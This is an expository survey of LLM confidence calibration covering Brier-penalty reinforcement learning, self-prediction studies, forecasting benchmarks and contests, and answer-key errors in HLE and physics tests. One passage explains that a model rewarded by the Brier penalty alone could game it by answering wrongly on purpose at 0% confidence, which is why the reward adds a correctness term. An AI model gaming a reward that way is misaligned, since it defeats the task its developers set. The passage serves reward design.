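Supervised training clearly helped. The paper's summary also states that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the table only partly supports this. Both reduced the ECE, mostly by raising accuracy, and only DPO lowered the AUROC. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that further reinforcement learning did not fix the model's confidence, but it does not show that reinforcement learning caused the problem. The training data also covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the results provide little evidence about new problems.

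*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that models trained with GRPO were 3% more accurate on average than those trained by imitation, but that most of their confidence values stayed close to 100%, as they had been before training.

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for a trivia question whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the supervised training, its confidence was nearly always close to 0% or 100%, so raising the threshold from 10% to 90% only increased the share of questions it looked up from 25% to 31%. After the training, the share ranged from under 2% to over 80%. At one setting, the model gained 95% of the possible improvement in accuracy while looking up only 58% of the questions.

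### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning need not ignore confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence q, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer with 100% confidence scores 1, and a wrong one scores -1. At 50% confidence, the scores are 0.75 and -0.25. A wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0.

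To see why honesty is the best policy, let p be the answer's chance of being right. The expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is a penalty for misstating the chance of success, and it is zero when q = p. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, and a stated confidence of 90% earns 0.27. On a very hard problem with a 5% chance of success, the average reward is about −0.81 for a stated confidence of 95% and close to zero for 5%. Under the ordinary reward, the average is p regardless of the stated confidence.

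An honest model earns p², which rises with p, so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward needs its first term because a model trained on the Brier penalty alone could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence.

The logarithmic score, another standard measure that rewards honest confidence, does not work as the penalty in this formula. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with an honest 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which would score 0.

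Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with and without the Brier term. They trained one set of models on factual questions with accompanying paragraphs, sometimes removing the evidence needed to answer, and another set on maths problems. They then tested each model on similar questions and on five or six other public tests.

| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC | ECE on other tests | AUROC on other tests |
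|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | No training | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Factual | Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 46 | 0.50 |
| Factual | With Brier term | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | No training | 56.1% | 39 | 0.56 | 45 | 0.53 |
| Maths | Right answers only | 72.9% | 26 | 0.47 | 49 | 0.52 |
| Maths | With Brier term | 72.7% | 10 | 0.67 | 25 | 0.60 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE on the factual questions fell from 53 to 37 points because accuracy rose by 23 points, to 63%. At that accuracy, a model that stated 100% confidence every time would have the same ECE and the same AUROC of 0.50. On the other tests, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse.

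The Brier term nearly removed the calibration error on familiar factual questions and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On other tests, it halved the error compared with the ordinary reward, but the remaining 21 to 25 points is still large. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. These other tests were also much easier for the model than HLE was for the models of early 2025, with an average accuracy above 50%.

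Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number lowered its ECE on factual questions from 37 to only 34 points. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 9 points even without that analysis.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) supports this with three other small models. The models were most overconfident when rewarded only for right answers, and less so with Brier-type rewards.

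Researchers disagree somewhat about whether calibration rewards hurt accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that the model changes that raise accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration, so training for both at once leads to a compromise. The formula above doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best possible outcome rather than how training gets there. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, the calibration reward lowered accuracy slightly on the questions used for training. With maths training, accuracy on other tests was 1.6 points lower than under the ordinary reward.

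Another difficulty, especially relevant to very hard problems, is that a model can only learn from the confidence values it produces during training. If it outputs 95% nearly every time, it will rarely output 10%, even where 10% would earn the best reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* shows that these rare values receive very little training signal, and proposes supervised training beforehand on examples that cover the whole scale. Damani and colleagues tried a simpler supervised stage before their maths training. It gave the best calibration, with an ECE of 18 points on the other tests, but accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

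These experiments used small open models, and evidence about how developers train confidence in frontier models is indirect. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten answers to their writers' ages and sexes. In the basic version of the task, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was 64% and its accuracy was 63%, while DeepSeek V4's stated confidence was 88% and its accuracy was 23%. Lee thinks OpenAI may have deliberately trained its model to be better calibrated. But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence did not correlate with whether its individual matches were right, and the test used only three short texts, so its results are weak evidence.

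### What a model learns when it learns to predict its accuracy

Models' internal activity seems to contain more information about their likely accuracy than their stated confidence does. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, a simple predictor based on a model's internal activity had an ECE 17 to 20 points lower than stated confidence on factual and logic questions, and a higher AUROC. The gains in maths were smaller. But such predictors need training on questions with known answers, and the experiments showed transfer only between tests in the same domain. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that training a model to predict its success on trivia transferred unevenly to other subjects.

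In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what such a model learns. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without written reasoning. The test questions came from topics or categories left out of training. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy.

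A correlation that high could arise in two ways. The model might have learned where it tends to be right, or it might have learned to detect how consistently it would give the same answer. Yax and colleagues measured consistency from the probabilities of the M options:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities) / log M

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if the model gives all the options equal probability and 1 if it gives everything to one option. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. If that option is wrong, the model's accuracy on the question is 1%, but its consistency is still 0.88.

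On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it consistently chose a wrong option, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing. In arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

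The difference appears to depend on how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The held-out arithmetic problems were similar to the training problems, whereas ophthalmology and philosophy were separate subjects. Models trained on arithmetic made predictions that tracked accuracy on other arithmetic questions, but tracked consistency on science or medicine questions. Across 38,581 test questions, the predictions shifted from tracking accuracy towards tracking consistency as the questions became less similar to the nearest training questions.

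Yax and colleagues attribute this to what a model can detect about itself. A model can detect how strongly it favours an answer on any question, including one unlike anything in its training. But it needs examples of its mistakes in a subject to learn that it is often wrong there. Because a model can favour a false answer as strongly as a true one, they suggest that it may have no internal way to detect errors it makes consistently.

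This could also account for the factual-question results of Damani and colleagues. The AUROC was about the same on familiar tests (0.69) and other tests (0.68), but the ECE rose from 3 to 21 points. A general signal such as consistency might still rank answers fairly well in a new subject, while the percentage the model learned to attach to it would be wrong. Nobody has tested this explanation.

Training a model to base its confidence on how consistent its answers are could leave it severely overconfident on new problems. Suppose that 90% of a model's most consistent answers to familiar questions are right, so training teaches it to state 90% confidence in such answers. It may then state 90% for equally consistent answers to new, very hard problems. If only 20% of those are right, it will be overconfident by 70 percentage points, even though the training worked as intended on every question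 the developers could check.

The study used small models that answered multiple-choice questions immediately, so the same limit may not apply to reasoning models. A model that solves a problem by a second method, or runs a program to check the result, can get evidence against an answer it would otherwise repeat every time, as long as the check doesn't contain the original mistake.

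## Questions about events after the training cutoff, 2025 to 2026

Questions about events after the training cutoff, such as the result of an election, are the cleanest test of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on new material, because the answers cannot appear in the training data. Newly written exam questions are a weaker test because they may closely resemble old ones.

Forecasts also differ from exam answers because the outcome depends partly on chance. The number of tendons attached to a hummingbird's bone is fixed, so an expert can be certain of it and be right. The best possible forecast of an election may give one side a 70% chance of winning, and the favored side will still lose about three in ten such elections. A single wrong forecast is therefore weak evidence of overconfidence, and detecting it requires many questions.

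Chance also limits the scores. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part comes from chance and the second from the forecaster's error. When p = 70%, the expected score is 0.21 for a forecast of 70% and 0.27 for a forecast of 95%. The expected score can be zero only if the event is certain or impossible.

### KalshiBench and the base rate

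*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events. Nel collected 1,531 yes-or-no questions and used a random sample of 300 that closed after 1 October 2025. Sports, politics and entertainment made up more than 60% of the sample. The prompt contained the question, the rules for settling it and an instruction to be calibrated.

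Nel measured the models against a forecaster who knows only how often the answer is "yes" and states that percentage every time. The Brier skill score makes this comparison:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / constant forecast's Brier score)

The skill score is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for the constant forecast, and negative for anything worse than the constant forecast. In this sample, 121 of the 300 answers were "yes" (40.3%), so the constant forecast assigns 40.3% to every question and has a Brier score of 0.403 × 0.597 = 0.2407. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227, which gives a skill score of 1 − 0.227/0.2407 = 0.057.

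| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence (points) | Reported ECE (points) | Reported skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 12.0 | 0.057 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 28.4 | −0.407 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 29.8 | −0.446 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 39.5 | −0.799 |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 29.7 | −0.437 |

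All five models were overconfident. When they stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong between 15% and 32% of the time. According to the reported skill scores, only Claude did better than the constant forecast.

The reported ECEs and skill scores probably make the other four models look much worse than they are. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", so a model that was 95% sure of "no" should have written 5. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a figure below 50% only once. It almost certainly reported its confidence in its own answer, and the scoring treated "no, 95%" as a 95% forecast of "yes". As a result, the paper's figures conflict. One table gives GPT-5.2 an accuracy of 34% at 90% confidence or more, while another gives an error rate of 28%. The 34% is the share of those questions where the outcome was "yes".

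The average confidence avoids this problem because it counts 5% for "yes" as 95% for "no". Together with the accuracy and the spread of the confidence figures, it allows a rough estimate of what the Brier scores would have been if every figure referred to the answer the model chose.

| Model | "No" answers | Figures below 50% | Reported Brier score | Estimated Brier score | Estimated skill score |
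|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 0.25 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 0.26 | −0.07 |

On these estimates, three models did better than the constant forecast and two did slightly worse. But with only 300 questions, luck could shift a model's Brier score by about 0.03 relative to the constant forecast, so none of the five is clearly better or worse. The accuracies are also too close to rank the models, since each has a margin of error of more than 5 points. The questions all closed within 46 days, so some outcomes may have been related.

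Nel concludes that extended reasoning harms calibration, because GPT-5.2 used about nine times as many tokens as Claude and had the worst ECE. But most of that ECE seems to come from the scoring. The study also compares models from different developers, which differ in much more than how long they reason, and it did not run any model at two levels of effort.

Nel lists October 2025 as the training cutoff of both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, so their training data could include some outcomes from the first weeks of the test. If so, this did not help them much, since Claude was the most accurate model and its data ended in April.

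### Scientific results before and after the cutoff

KalshiBench contains only new questions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared new material with material that could have been in the training data. The study wrote questions about 4,760 scientific results from January 2024 to March 2026, most of them from papers in Nature, Science and Cell or from widely read AI papers.

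For each result, they tried to write up to four kinds of question with definite answers:

- a true statement, such as whether researchers will show a certain effect by a certain month
- a false version with a changed detail
- a choice between four methods that might produce the result
- a request for the month in which the result would appear

For a sample of 500 results, the questions were divided into those from before and after each model's training cutoff: August 2025 for GPT-5.4, July 2024 for DeepSeek R1 and January 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each cell below gives the figure for questions from before the cutoff, then the figure for those from after it, for models without web search.

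| Questions | Measure | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Accuracy | 85% → 82% | 67% → 57% | 77% → 72% |
| Methods | ECE (points) | 4.0 → 4.1 | 25.2 → 33.2 | 7.4 → 4.0 |
| Methods | Brier score | 0.114 → 0.133 | 0.279 → 0.353 | 0.166 → 0.202 |
| Methods | Overconfidence (points) | 0.3 → −0.5 | 24.6 → 33.2 | −5.1 → −0.8 |
| True and false statements | Accuracy | 49% → 53% | 47% → 48% | 49% → 57% |
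| True statements | ECE (points) | 10.9 → 15.2 | 21.5 → 22.1 | 40.1 → 44.8 |
| True statements | Brier score | 0.238 → 0.242 | 0.186 → 0.146 | 0.370 → 0.391 |
| True statements | Overconfidence (points) | 6.7 → 7.1 | 21.3 → 4.5 | 40.1 → 44.8 |
| False statements | ECE (points) | 33.8 → 21.1 | 49.7 → 56.4 | 18.7 → 19.3 |
| False statements | Brier score | 0.350 → 0.296 | 0.397 → 0.442 | 0.266 → 0.213 |
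| False statements | Overconfidence (points) | 33.8 → 21.1 | −3.9 → 14.1 | 5.3 → −11.9 |
| Dates | Score (1 is the exact month) | 0.28 → 0.24 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.25 → 0.27 |
| Dates | ECE (points) | 32.1 → 33.9 | 49.7 → 27.8 | 31.1 → 25.1 |
| Dates | Brier score | 0.190 → 0.188 | 0.280 → 0.156 | 0.171 → 0.131 |
| Dates | Overconfidence (points) | 32.1 → 33.9 | 49.4 → 27.8 | 31.1 → 25.1 |

On the questions about methods, which give the clearest comparison, all three models were less accurate after the cutoff. GPT-5.4's average confidence fell with its accuracy, from about 85% to 82%, so the model stayed well calibrated. R1's confidence stayed at about 90%, so its overconfidence grew by almost as much as its accuracy fell. Claude's confidence also barely changed, at just over 70%. Claude had been underconfident before the cutoff, and its calibration improved only because its accuracy dropped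 to the level of its confidence.

R1's 10-point fall is probably partly due to chance. In the full set of questions, its accuracy on methods fell by only 3 points, compared with 4 for GPT-5.4 and 6 for Claude.

Accuracy on the statements was close to the 50% expected from guessing, even for those from before the cutoff. The models evidently did not remember most of the earlier results, although these could have been in their training data. The "before" half is therefore a poor stand-in for familiar material, so the small differences in the table do not show that newness is harmless.

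The halves differ in other ways too:

- The later half covers later research, which may have a different mix of subjects and difficulty.
- Each model has its own cutoff, so the models' halves contain different questions. GPT-5.4 had only 123 results after its cutoff, and R1 only 119 before.
- The models tended to predict dates that were too late, so later results were closer to their guesses. R1's date score could have doubled for this reason alone.

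The way the statements were written may also exaggerate overconfidence. One question asked whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief from opioids in mice without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. Wu and colleagues had based the question on a published paper, so the right answer was "yes". GPT-5.4 answered "no" because it judged such a specific finding unlikely, which was sensible, since most specific findings one could describe never appear. Selecting questions by their outcome can make a reasonable forecaster look overconfident, as can choosing exam questions because models had failed them.

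A general preference for "yes" or "no" also affects these figures. Claude tended to answer "no", which made it badly overconfident on true statements, while GPT-5.4 tended to answer "yes" and was more overconfident on false ones. R1's results on false statements from before the cutoff are harder to explain. Its average confidence nearly matched its accuracy, yet its ECE was 50 points, so large errors in opposite directions must have cancelled out in the average. R1 may sometimes have given the probability of the event instead of its confidence in its answer, the reverse of GPT-5.2's apparent mistake in KalshiBench.

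### What web search changed

Wu and colleagues repeated the test with two kinds of web search. One returned only information from before the cutoff, so the model still had to forecast later results. The other was unrestricted, so the model could look for the published answer. These are the results for questions after the cutoff:

| Model | Measure | No search | Search before cutoff | Unrestricted search |
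|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Accuracy on methods | 82% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | Overconfidence on false statements (points) | 21.1 | 46.1 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Accuracy on methods | 57% | 64% | 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Overconfidence on false statements (points) | 14.1 | 19.9 | 29.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Accuracy on methods | 72% | 70% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Overconfidence on false statements (points) | −11.9 | −1.6 | 11.5 |

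Older information helped only R1 choose the right method. Unrestricted search helped all three models and cut Claude's overconfidence on true statements from 45 to 8 points, but it made all three more overconfident on false statements. In one case, GPT-5.4 found a real paper on metal catalysts and answered "yes", but missed that the question had added a particle size limit not mentioned in the paper's summary.

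Chance does not fully explain the weak forecasts. When people and GPT-4o read the same search results and judged statements about 100 AI results, people were right 73% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%. But the AI results were already public, so some people may have partly remembered them, and GPT-4o was an old model by then.

### Forecasting contests in 2026

AI forecasting looks much better in live contests. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a seasonal Cup in which people and AI systems predict the same events. An AI won it for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The previous Cup's top AI had come third, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that luck matters a good deal in a contest of about fifty questions. But more than one AI system did well, with three in the top five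 on 20 August, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville works with a company that builds one of the competing systems.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Each team's forecast combines those of its members. The scores below, from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are averages per question. A negative score means the professionals did better.

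| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot.

These scores do not measure calibration directly, but they leave little room for severe overconfidence. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, the professionals state 70% and the bots state 95%. The bots' expected score is

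100 × [0.7 × ln(0.95/0.70) + 0.3 × ln(0.05/0.30)] ≈ −32

A bot team that made this mistake regularly would fall far behind, unless it was much better informed than the professionals on other questions.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done since.

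### How a system can be better calibrated than its model

Systems that do well in these contests rarely rely on one answer from one model. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, gathered news from several services and combined forecasts from multiple runs, according to its developer's description published by Metaculus.

Combining forecasts from several runs helps when their errors differ, even if no single run becomes better calibrated. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and three runs give 95%, 75% and 40%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.27, 0.21 and 0.30. The average is 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. The median forecast, 75%, has an expected score of 0.21.

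Taking the median of several runs cannot correct an error that every run shares. To correct such an error, a developer needs a record of past forecasts and outcomes. If events that the system rated at 90% happened only 75% of the time, the developer can apply the temperature adjustment that Kadavath and colleagues used in 2022. A temperature of 2 lowers a 90% forecast to 75%, although the model's stated confidence stays at 90%. No such correction appears in the description of GreeneiBot2, so it is unclear how much the leading systems depend on one.

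The contests offer some support for combining forecasts. In the spring comparison with the professionals, the best bot scored −4.51 on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The difference could be due to chance, and the best bots were already combining several runs. Adding weaker bots made the forecasts worse, and in the summer the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Metaculus also ran 65 simple bots, all with the same prompt. The prompt asked for a scenario leading to each outcome and advised the model to give extra weight to the status quo. One of these bots won the tournament in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in spring 2026. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

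It is hard to say how much of the specialised systems' lead comes from combining forecasts, because they also differ in their models and in how they search for news. The contrast with KalshiBench is similarly hard to attribute to combining forecasts, since its models answered once, using only the question and its rules. A correction based on past outcomes depends on new questions resembling the old ones. Such a correction is much easier to maintain for forecasting contests, which supply hundreds of settled questions each season, than for problems whose answers may take years to check.

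## Wrong answer keys and confident models that were right, 2025 to 2026

Events settle forecasting questions, but exams are graded against an answer key that may be wrong. When it is, a model that gives the right answer with 95% confidence counts as confidently mistaken. This must happen fairly often on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose organisers estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of its public answers. Such errors can badly distort the results of a model that gets most questions right, though they hardly affect those of a model that gets nearly everything wrong.

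### How errors in the key add up

At 95% confidence, a right answer normally adds 0.0025 to the sum behind the Brier score. With a wrong key, it adds 0.9025.

Let *a* be the share of a model's answers that are actually right, *c* its average confidence and *k* the share of questions with a wrong key. Suppose the wrong keys are spread evenly over the questions and the model's own mistakes never match them. Then

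measured accuracy = a(1 − k)

measured overconfidence = c − a(1 − k) = (c − a) + ak

The last term, *ak*, is the overconfidence that the key adds. It grows in proportion to the model's true accuracy. With 15% of the keys wrong, the results are:

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy | Added overconfidence | Share of "wrong" answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 6.8% | 1.2 points | 1% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 3.0 points | 4% |
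| 50% | 42.5% | 7.5 points | 13% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 12.0 points | 38% |
| 95% | 80.8% | 14.3 points | 74% |

A perfectly calibrated model that is right 95% of the time would look overconfident by 14 percentage points, and about three quarters of its answers marked wrong would be correct.

Wrong answer keys also lower measured discrimination. Suppose a model gives 80 right answers at 95% confidence and 20 wrong ones at 20%, which is a perfect AUROC of 1. If 15% of the keys are wrong, 12 of the right answers are marked as mistakes and the AUROC drops to 0.81.

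The assumption that wrong keys are spread evenly is probably false for HLE, because contributors could submit only questions that the leading models had "failed". For example, 5% of 1,000 candidate questions might have wrong keys, and a model might be able to solve 60% of the questions of either kind. It would fail 380 of the 950 questions with correct keys and all 50 with wrong keys, since even its right answers wouldn't match the wrong keys. The filter would keep these 430 questions, raising the share with wrong keys from 5% to 12%. The model would be able to solve 30 of the 430, and all 30 would have wrong keys.

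### The FutureHouse audit

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against published research. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

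Phan and colleagues partly replicated the finding. In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when a single expert's disagreement was enough to count an answer as disputed.

Some of the difference between 18% and 29% may come from what each team counted. An answer can conflict with the published literature and still be right, particularly on an exam that let contributors use unpublished research. Experts can also disagree about a correct answer or all accept a wrong one. Neither figure should be applied to the whole exam. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up 18% of HLE, so a 29% error rate in those subjects would affect only about 5% of all answers.

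### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 paper from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, sorted all 2,500 questions, across every subject, by whether they could be trusted. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately, while several models attempted it eight times. In-house experts then approved 668 questions as they stood. For the rest, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, models suggested others, and the in-house experts chose a final version. They repaired 1,143 questions and marked the other 689 as uncertain.

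Nearly three quarters of the questions were not approved, but fewer had wrong answers, because many had flaws only in the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score. The score gains imply that repairs to the question or answer affected about 26% of the text-only questions. GPT-5.2, for example, gained 38.0 points on those questions and 9.95 on the full set (9.95/38.0 = 26%). Among the questions that failed the first check, the answer was wrong for 38% of those in biology and medicine, close to the 37% in maths.

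One faulty answer concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because different calculations on the graphics chip can produce slightly different probabilities. The repaired answer is exactly 1, since in theory

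acceptance rate = min(1, P(token | target) / P(token | draft)) = 1

The original answer had some basis, since small numerical differences do occur on real hardware. The correction therefore also involved some judgement about what the question meant.

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, but their results table covers seven. "Repaired questions" below means only those whose wording or answer changed.

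| Model | Accuracy, full set | Calibration error, full set | Accuracy, repaired questions | Calibration error, repaired questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56% → 49% | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45% → 36% | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55% → 46% | 14% → 48% | 70% → 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40% → 32% | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% |
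| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 73% → 63% | 8% → 43% | 83% → 47% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56% → 46% | 8% → 47% | 70% → 28% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% → 38% | 66% → 57% | 14% → 48% | 79% → 44% |

Accuracy rose by about 8 to 12 points on the full set and 30 to 40 on the repaired questions. In every row, calibration error fell by nearly as many points, which means the models' average confidence hardly changed. They looked better calibrated because more of their answers counted as right.

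Most of the overconfidence remained after the repairs. On the full set, the repairs reduced each model's calibration error by between an eighth and a fifth, leaving errors of 32% to 63%. The full set seems to include the 689 uncertain questions in their original form, so faulty questions may still account for some of the remaining error.

### Whether confidence can reveal a faulty question

Zhai and colleagues also compared models' confidence on the original and repaired versions of questions with faulty wording. Average confidence was higher on the repaired versions for every model, by 1.8 to 11.1 points, so low confidence, if anything, was a sign of faulty wording.

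This comparison reveals little about wrong answers in the key, because models aren't given the key and errors in it cannot affect their confidence. A confident answer that disagrees with the key is a more useful sign. In the earlier example with 80% true accuracy and 15% wrong keys, graders would mark 32 of every 100 answers wrong. Those 32 would include all 15 questions with wrong keys, so rechecking them would find every error in the key with about a third of the work of rechecking all 100. At 8% true accuracy, the 15 would be among 93 answers marked wrong.

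### The risk in using models to correct the key

This kind of search introduces its own bias. If reviewers look hardest at questions where models disagree with the key, they will correct errors that lowered the models' scores and miss errors that the models share. Reviewers may also accept a model's fluent but mistaken solution. Both problems would raise measured accuracy and lower measured overconfidence.

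Models took part in both stages of Alibaba's work. The prompt for drafting repairs, for instance, gave a model the official answer and earlier models' responses. Zhai and colleagues used the models' output only as supporting evidence and left the decisions to experts. They also warned that agreement among models does not prove an answer right. If one repair in ten still adopted a wrong answer that a model also gave, that model's measured accuracy would be about 10 points too high on the repaired questions and 2.6 points too high on the full set.

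Every model scored higher on the repaired questions than on the full set (43% against 29% for Grok 4.1 Fast, for example), which such a bias could explain. But HLE's original filter could also explain it, because the filter removed questions that models answered correctly, except where a wrong key marked the correct answer as wrong. Experts could distinguish between the two explanations by checking a sample of the repairs without seeing any model's answer. There is no sign that the process favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose gain of 8 points on the full set was about average or slightly below.

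### How much this explains about the launch models

Four of the five launch models had calibration errors above 80% on HLE and answered 8% or less of the questions correctly. Faulty answer keys can account for only a small part of those calibration errors.

o1 stated 93% confidence on average and scored 8.0%, a gap of 85 points. If 15.4% of the keys were wrong and evenly spread, its true accuracy was 8.0/0.846, or 9.5%, and the gap shrinks by 1.5 points. Because o1 helped to filter the questions, the keys may have hurt it more than that. In the most extreme case, it was right on every question with a wrong key. Its true accuracy would then be 23.4% and the gap about 70 points.

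The first estimate is probably much closer to the truth. Alibaba's repairs raised the accuracy of far stronger models by 8 to 12 points, and o1 would probably have gained less. Subtracting the full 15 points from the four calibration errors would still leave them between roughly 68% and 74%.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

By 2026 the best models were accurate enough for errors in the answer key to matter. If 15.4% of the key's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly would score about 85%. Phan and colleagues call this kind of limit the "noise ceiling". A model could exceed it by giving the same wrong answers as the key, but this would rarely happen by luck on questions that require an exact answer. A score well above the ceiling would therefore suggest that the model had seen the key in training.

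The Center for AI Safety released the 17 September 2026 version of HLE-Rolling after a year of corrections based on internal checks and comments from outside experts. The organisers want researchers to be able to switch to it once models approach the ceiling of the original exam. Corrected answer keys should lower measured overconfidence, but the harder questions added at the same time will probably raise it. Regrading a model's old answers to the questions that appear in both versions would isolate the effect of the corrected keys.

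HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, followed on 22 September. The leading model scores about 80% on it. At that accuracy, each additional 1% of wrong answer keys adds 0.8 points of apparent overconfidence, ten times as much as at 8% accuracy. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now includes HLE-Diamond in its main index and lists the original HLE among its legacy tests.

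### Physics problems where the experts were wrong

Errors also turned up in a much smaller test written by leading specialists. In October 2026, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in a day or less. Many adapt a recent calculation to a new case, and each has an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. One requires redoing a published five-dimensional black-hole calculation in four dimensions, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

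GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have failed several problems besides the one that no agent solved. Chandra and colleagues took Astra's answers back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once those errors were corrected, all of these answers were correct. Astra's final score, with web search and other tools, was 49 out of 50, or 98%. If "several" means at least three, its score under the original key was 92% or lower.

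Chandra and colleagues did not ask the agents for their confidence. But if Astra had stated 95% confidence on average, it would have looked overconfident by at least 3 points under the original key and underconfident by 3 under the corrected one. Its score comes from a single run, so differences of that size could also be due to chance.

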